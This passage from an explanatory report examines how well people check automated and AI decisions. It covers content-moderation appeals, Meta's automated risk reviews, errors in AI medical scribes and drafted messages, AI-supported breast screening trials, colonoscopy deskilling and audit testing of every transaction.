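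The centre saw the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up. It overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. These rates have the same problem as those for ordinary appeals, and campaign groups submitted many of the cases. One of these groups, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. This fits the Meta employees' complaint about other languages, but digiQ chose which posts to submit.

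The centre made 7,378 decisions, 72% of its total, without seeing the disputed post. It can find for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days. Users won 88% of all decisions, including these defaults. Default decisions are recorded as overturned decisions, but they are close to a check in name only.

Account suspensions show the problem most clearly. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but got the relevant content in fewer than 150. It overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could review. In some cases platforms said they couldn't find the content, and in others they sent only the user's profile text. Outsiders can therefore examine only the decisions for which platforms supply the content.

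The centre's decisions aren't binding either, although the DSA requires platforms to engage in good faith. Of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two other campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The process can work well for an individual. For example, a Czech photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025 over a nude photo that Facebook had removed even though its blurring met Meta's rules, and Meta restored the photo in March.

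### Meta's review of its own products

A platform can also prevent harm by checking new features before release. At Meta, staff used to assess whether a change might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and a product team couldn't launch without their approval. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and how the team must address them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions.

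The documents NPR saw included plans to consider automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta, because many decisions in a sensitive area can be routine. But the share of assessments that is automated doesn't show how much of the risk goes without human review. If most of the possible harm lies in a few projects, it matters most whether a person reviews those.

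That depends heavily on the product team. A questionnaire captures only what the team knows and chooses to disclose, whereas Meta's system for code changes, described earlier, reads the code itself before deciding whether a person should read it too. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, which gives them a reason not to ask for a slower review.

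Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". According to Sherman, people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the rules don't cover or the automated review flags goes to a person.

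If the system works as Sherman describes, it is more like an automated checklist than an AI that assesses risk. Such a checklist may be more reliable than staff who have to remember every rule, but an unfamiliar product may look familiar on a form, so no person reviews it. Sherman expected Meta to extend the process from privacy, AI governance, youth protection and safety to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright.

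Meta had begun replacing most risk assessments for new features with AI by June 2025, according to heise online. Neither Sherman nor Meta, in its reply to NPR, gave results from the audits. As with the code changes, Meta could test the system by having people independently assess a random sample of the projects that received an instant decision.

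## Do clinicians check the notes and messages that AI drafts?

A clinician usually has to sign or send an AI-drafted note or message before it takes effect, whereas software on social platforms now removes many posts without human review. How much this step protects patients depends on how closely the clinician reads the draft.

### From writing a note to signing it

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, often through a phone app. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford the draft arrives within minutes in four sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section documents that the clinician has reviewed the note, but it can't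 show how careful the review was.

A clinician who writes a note chooses what to include while writing, but one who signs an AI draft has to compare it with their memory of the visit, perhaps after seeing several other patients, or with the transcript if the tool provides one. Working from a draft can be much quicker. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that clinicians in simulated primary-care visits spent 36.3% of the time on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one.

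A clinician who needs an interpreter cannot catch the interpreter's errors in an AI-drafted note by remembering the visit, because they never understood the patient's own words. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of an interpreter's 20 errors into its notes and another carried 12.

### What the drafts get wrong

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial AI scribes on eight acted consultations and compared their notes with the transcripts. Four doctors then rated how much each error could matter to the patient. Every scribe made errors, and most of the errors were omissions.

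| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Statement that contradicts the conversation | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Invented statement | 7.8% | 18.8% |

An omission was less likely to be serious than a false statement, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a different mix of errors. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, used AI models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors, and had other AI reviewers try to refute each suspected error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check, and only 23.1% of the surviving errors were omissions. One note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes described physical examinations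 in notes of telephone calls.

The scribes in this test had no patient record, which would have supplied real identities and dates. If invented ones are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The standard of review affects the results far more. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that the AI reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Differences this large could explain why published audits disagree so much about omissions.

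Notes that clinicians write themselves are also far from complete. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A high error count therefore doesn't prove that an AI scribe is worse than the doctor it replaces. But human note-takers did better in a direct comparison by Reddy and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues summarise. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored notes from 11 AI scribes below notes from 18 human note-takers on every measure.

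The Canadian province of Ontario gave little weight to accuracy when it chose AI scribes for its doctors to buy. Evaluators gave each vendor two simulated recordings. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy made up 4% of a vendor's score, while the vendor's presence in Ontario made up 30%, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) points out that the results cover tools in use up to summer 2025. Newer versions may do better.

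Under the guidelines, Ontario's doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding such a confirmation. A provincial minister answered that "doctors make any final decisions", CP24 (2026) reported. The minister's answer assumes that doctors catch the errors. A confirmation box would not show whether they do, like the operator's log that Bainbridge criticised.

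### Omissions leave nothing to point at

A reader who sees nifedipine in a note can ask whether the patient really takes it. If the note leaves out an allergy, the reader has to remember the allergy and notice that it's missing, without any cue from the text.

AI checkers have great difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took sound notes and either removed one fact or added or altered one, then had AI models score each note against the transcript. Eight versions of the checker scored the faulty note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Telling the models to look for missing information mostly made them flag more notes, both faulty and sound.

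The model found omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. A hospital that used it as a second check would still miss most of the omissions.

People may be less prone to this weakness. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages, doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, although they caught few of either.

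### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues published this experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it to the fictitious patient. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

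- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and five caught the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error in it.

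Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would have counted these as checked.

Even so, 90% of the doctors said after the task that they trusted the tool, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. In this test, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If errors are rarer in a real inbox, and if people miss a larger share of rare errors in text, as they do in images, doctors could miss even more of them in practice.

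The experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk. Every message came with a draft, so the results can't show how many doctors would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The results also don't show how well doctors notice omissions in visit notes. In the experiment, the patient's message was on the screen and contained the clue to what the reply had left out, but the clue to an omission in a visit note may exist only in the doctor's memory.

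Clinicians don't use most of the message drafts they receive. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of their drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. Rejecting a draft protects the patient from its errors, but a low rate of use doesn't show how carefully clinicians read the drafts they send.

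### What clinicians change before they sign

Clinicians do correct facts in AI scribes' notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. One passage could involve several of these. Changes in wording and style were much less common.

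Guo and colleagues chose only notes that somebody had edited, so their sample can't show how many drafts clinicians signed unchanged. It also can't show whether clinicians edit less as they get used to an AI scribe, the pattern Yu and colleagues looked for among code reviewers.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them frequent users. Some drafts had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient or presented a possible diagnosis as definite. The clinicians also added details the AI had left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied, so they do notice some omissions. They also edited to protect themselves legally, to satisfy billing rules and to shorten notes that were "too wordy".

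Clinicians seem to vary widely in how much they correct AI drafts. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British GPs who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of their documentation, 16% corrected a tenth or less. The 16% may have had better drafts or read them less closely.

### What the randomised trials measured

Trials of AI scribes have mostly tested whether they save time and reduce burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be chance. Doctors with either scribe reported somewhat less stress and burnout.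 They used the scribes in only about 30% of their visits, so the effect in those visits may have been larger.

The doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. But they could report only the errors they noticed, so the AI scribes would have looked more accurate if the doctors had read less carefully.

In another trial, clinicians began using an AI scribe at different, randomly assigned times. They spent about 22 minutes less per day on documentation and were less exhausted, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Note quality did not fall. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, lists a third randomised trial in which burnout and time spent on notes also fell.

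The time saving is less certain when researchers combine the evidence. In the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the range for the effect on documentation time runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a non-randomized comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. The savings were so modest that one of the researchers thought they were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

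Most of this research did not measure whether the doctors who signed the notes caught the scribe's errors. The time saved doesn't show how carefully they checked, because a doctor can save 22 minutes a day by typing less or by skimming the drafts. Future trials could compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, or plant errors as Biro and colleagues did.

### The note becomes a bill

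In the United States, a hospital's billing team uses the signed note to decide what to charge the insurer. More complex visits get higher billing codes, for which insurers pay more. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that the more detail a note has, "the more coding and billing we can do". Vendors advertise this effect. Axios cites a case study in which one scribe raised revenue by as much as $1,000 per provider per month.

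The market research firm Trilliant Health examined insurance claims from six health systems and found that high-intensity outpatient codes became more common after the systems adopted scribes. Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* notes that the increase may reflect more accurate notes rather than overbilling. A doctor who used to leave out half of what happened in a visit may have been charging too little. Diagnostic billing codes became more accurate in the trial with staggered starting times, which gives this explanation some support.

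Insurers are more suspicious. A Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis of maternity care found that coding had diverged from clinical practice and contributed to about $22 million in extra spending in 2023–2024, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*. Another insurance-industry analysis looked at the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest. Their share of complex admissions rose 13 points between April 2022 and March 2025, from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with 4.2 points at other hospitals. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), which reports these figures, says none of the three analyses it covers proves that AI was the cause. Because the second analysis selected the hospitals with the fastest growth, it was also certain to find a large gap, whatever the cause.

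Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes part of the growth to older and sicker patients. Both sides may be partly right, but patients' health usually changes slowly, so it would not easily explain a sudden jump just after a hospital adopts a scribe. Finding out whether the bills are inflated requires comparing them with the care patients received.

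Some insurers have cut payments without waiting for that evidence. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many mid- and high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code, according to Digital Health Insights. A 2026 Indiana law restricts the practice by requiring insurers to notify providers and offer an appeal, and by forbidding them to lower a claim using AI alone, according to AASM's *States challenge private insurer E/M downcoding*.

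Saving a doctor time can therefore create work for someone else. If a scribe saves a doctor 22 minutes a day, but the insurer lowers two of that day's claims and the billing staff spend 15 minutes contesting each, the practice loses eight minutes overall. The insurer also needs people to handle the appeals. A trial that measures only the doctor's time would still record a saving.

The insurer's check also can't make up for a clinician signing a note without checking it carefully. The insurer can compare the billing code with the note and find a code that the note doesn't justify, but it can't tell whether the note is true. Fox and colleagues found notes that recorded advice the clinician had not given in that visit. Counselling can help to justify a higher charge, so invented counselling could make a bill look better supported.

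### When a fuller record helps

More detailed notes can make later checks easier. In a survey of 279 doctors described in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some said that scribes captured visits more completely, which could help with later assessments and continuity of care. For example, a colleague who takes over a patient may find a symptom that a hurried doctor would not have typed.

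Extra length alone does not make a note much more useful. Draper and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a scribe's note and the number of errors in it, and the notes scored worst for brevity and organisation. A long note also gives the signing doctor more to read and makes an invented detail harder to spot among the true ones.

The recording may be more valuable to later reviewers than the note. If a clinic keeps the recording or its transcript, an auditor can compare the note with what people said, which was impossible when the only record was the one the doctor typed. The fact-by-fact check for omissions works only with a transcript. Keeping recordings reduces patients' privacy, but if a clinic deletes them, the next doctor, the billing team and the insurer have only the note.

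## Can software replace the second reader of a medical image?

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this double reading in Germany, where the two radiologists read the images independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

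Double reading takes a lot of skilled labour, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

Several breast screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark now use AI for part of the image reading, ScienceBlog reports. Breast screening is an unusually good test of such a change because researchers can follow the women afterwards and count the cancers that screening missed.

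### One reader or two

The main evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported screening worked. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Meta also uses risk tiering for code changes, but in MASAI a person still read every examination.

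For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they had read the images and switched the marks on. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went to ordinary double reading.

Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added data on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

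| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

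Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

MASAI doesn't show that one radiologist is as good as two. The software determined whose scans got a second reader and also helped radiologists find cancers, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The trial also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced.

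### Why interval cancers are the best test

The number of cancers found at screening is a poor measure of how many were missed. It can also rise because the new procedure finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers usually come to light because the woman notices symptoms, so counting them doesn't depend on what the radiologist or the software saw. Counts of successful appeals and reversed code changes, by contrast, include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and acted on.

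The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some were invisible at screening or had not yet developed. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. They sorted the cases into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those that the first readers had missed. If cases with no sign make up 60% of interval cancers, a reading procedure that misses 25% more of the visible ones raises the total by only 10%, so a trial needs a great many women to detect the difference.

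MASAI's rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result is therefore compatible with about a third fewer interval cancers or with almost a fifth more, which would be about 0.3 additional cases per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard.

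The AI-supported group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as many. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the 76 would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity can't distinguish between these explanations, because every cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not the cancer would have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, the AI-supported group did not have more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be harmless.

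Other studies tested replacing the second reader more directly. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, software and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Software alone found 2% fewer, with a range from 7% fewer to 4% more. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past images of 50,000 women from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). One human reader plus AI did no worse than two human readers, within a 5% margin, once people had settled the disagreements.

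### When radiologists choose whether to use the tool

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, is much larger than MASAI but harder to interpret. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose an image viewer with or without AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

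The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers without the warning.

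After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6%. Recalls were about equal. But the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. The control group therefore contained more women who were likely to have cancer. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them, could easily have ended up in either group. Several alternative analyses gave similar results. But no adjustment can correct for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist switching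 viewers after noticing something odd in an image.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal". In the control group, where the tag was hidden, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did. The numbers are small, and radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the difference. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, the safety net's 204 diagnoses would far outnumber them. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet counted interval cancers, so how many cancers screening missed is unknown.

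### When the software is wrong

These studies measured the net effect of software that was usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when it is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

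| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI suggested a wrong one. The study didn't compare them with radiologists working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, and the ChatGPT trial with doctors in Pakistan had the same problem. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

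In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these images slightly less closely when they had the AI tool. Familiarity with the cases can't easily explain the fall, since it should have helped the readers.

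However, the readers did not always follow the tool. When it wrongly marked healthy tissue, they correctly cleared 39% of those cases, up from 21% without AI. Failing to mark an abnormality seems to have been more dangerous than wrongly marking healthy tissue.

These experiments are compatible with MASAI's good results, because the harm from misplaced trust depends on how often the software misses a cancer. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists' detection of those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers. They would then miss about three more cancers. The software still helps overall if radiologists find at least four more of the other 90. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers, a far higher share than in this example.

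### Does the remaining reader stay skilled?

When only one radiologist reads most cases, it matters more whether that person can still find a cancer without help. The best-known evidence on whether doctors lose such skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others.

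The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. In examinations with AI, they found at least one in 25.3%, also below the earlier level.

Deskilling is one possible explanation, but the patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If doctors were hurrying or the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen with and without AI. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,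 considers the missing inspection times an important gap and suspects that differences between the patients still affected the result. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating".

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but had no clear gain or loss afterwards.

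The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss could have been temporary. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the fall in Poland. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven.

MASAI provides little evidence about deskilling because its radiologists kept practising without AI. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use it. In a programme that used AI for everyone, they would not get that unaided practice. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it.

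### Why the replacement worked

Breast screening has known outcomes, which let the Swedish researchers test the new arrangement before relying on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their first check, which looked at whether detection had declined among about 80,000 women. They later counted interval cancers. Known outcomes help only if someone checks them in time. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recalls that US clinics widely adopted an earlier kind of computer-aided detection. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

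The task is also stable. Radiologists look at standard views of the breast and decide whether to recall the woman, whereas one code change may have little in common with the next. Developers can therefore calibrate a risk score on past cases and predict how it will sort new ones. In PRAIM, the developers aimed to tag 60% of examinations as "normal" and trigger the safety net for 1.5%, and the actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. New machines or a different population could change these proportions, so a programme has to keep checking them.

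In MASAI, at least one person read every case, so the trial can't show whether this was necessary. In a hypothetical version of PRAIM where nobody read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, but the 20 cancers that readers found among those examinations would have been missed. If the software later became worse at recognising cancer, no reader would be checking those examinations to notice, and the rise in interval cancers could take two years to appear.

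## Does testing every transaction make an audit stronger than testing a sample?

Auditors have traditionally tested a small sample of a company's transactions and used it to draw a conclusion about the rest. Software can now examine every transaction, but someone still has to decide which of its warnings to dismiss, and some errors leave no trace in the records it searches.

### What 59 clean entries can show

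A large company may record millions of transactions a year, and checking one properly can mean finding the contract, the delivery record and the payment. Checking them all by hand would cost far more than it was worth. It is also unnecessary, because an auditor promises only that the accounts are very probably free of material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors.

Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of the entries in a very large ledger are wrong. If exactly 5% were wrong, each randomly chosen entry would have a 95% chance of being right, and n entries would all be right with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs a sample large enough to bring that probability down to 5%:

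0.95ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The auditor therefore has to test 59 entries and find no errors. After finding one error, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no second error to draw the same conclusion.

A sample of 59 entries is enough whether the ledger has 100,000 entries or 100 million. The sample size needed depends much more on how rare an error the auditor wants to rule out.

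| Error rate to rule out | Entries to test without finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Sampling works well for finding common errors, such as a billing system that applies the wrong price to one order in ten, but it often misses rare ones. If 100 entries in a million are wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Missing them often doesn't matter, because 100 small mistakes won't mislead an investor, but one fraudulent entry can be large enough to do so.

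Auditors therefore don't rely on random samples alone. *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, sets out three ways of choosing what to test. An auditor can test a representative sample, specific entries (such as all sales above a certain amount), or everything.

### Ten thousand flags for 90 errors

Auditors already run software over whole accounts, mostly for revenue, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments. Some tools apply simple rules, such as flagging every sale where the shipping date differs from the invoice date. Others use machine learning to find unusual patterns.

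Suppose a tool checks a ledger of 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 90% of the wrong entries, but also 1% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong entries | Sound entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags point to a real error. Examining them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or five months of one person's time.

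The tool is still very useful. An auditor with time to examine 1,200 entries would probably find no errors in a random sample of the ledger, but about 11 in a random sample of the flagged entries. Making the tool more sensitive would hardly reduce the share of false flags, since even if it caught all 100 errors, only 1% of its flags would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the tool flagged 0.1% of the sound entries instead of 1%, about 8% of the flags would be real, and examining all the flags would take 91 hours.

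With a tool like this, the auditor now mainly judges which flags to dismiss rather than which entries to sample. An auditor who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99% of the time. If an auditor overlooked 30% of the 90 real errors among the flags, as volunteers did with rare targets in the baggage-screening experiment, 27 would get through. The tool missed another ten, so 37 errors would go undetected in total.

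An auditor short of time might test a random sample of the flags instead. But a sample of 59 flags has about a 59% chance of containing no real errors. A clean sample would show only that fewer than 5% of the flags are real errors, which could still mean about 500 errors. Sampling the flags therefore brings back the weakness that testing every entry was supposed to remove.

### What US auditors must do with a flag

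Accounting firms and others asked the PCAOB whether auditors could sample flagged items or had to test them all. The PCAOB chose not to set a fixed procedure. Its amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so companies that report by calendar year are first affected in their 2026 accounts. The amendments cover the use of software tools in general to analyze electronic information and contain no specific rules for AI.

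When a test of individual transactions produces items that need investigation, the auditor must determine whether they point to a misstatement or to a weakness in the company's controls. The auditor must consider the items together as well as separately, because 200 small differences may have one cause. An auditor who tests only specific entries must also decide whether the rest could reasonably contain a material misstatement, and test further if so.

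The PCAOB lets auditors group flags that have something in common, though unrelated flags may not be suitable for grouping. For example, invoices and payments may differ only because of exchange rate changes that the contracts allow for and the company has accounted for correctly. If this explained 8,000 of the 10,089 flags in the example, a single investigation could clear them and leave 2,089, of which about 4% would be real errors. But if 20 of the real errors fit the same description, the auditor would dismiss those too.

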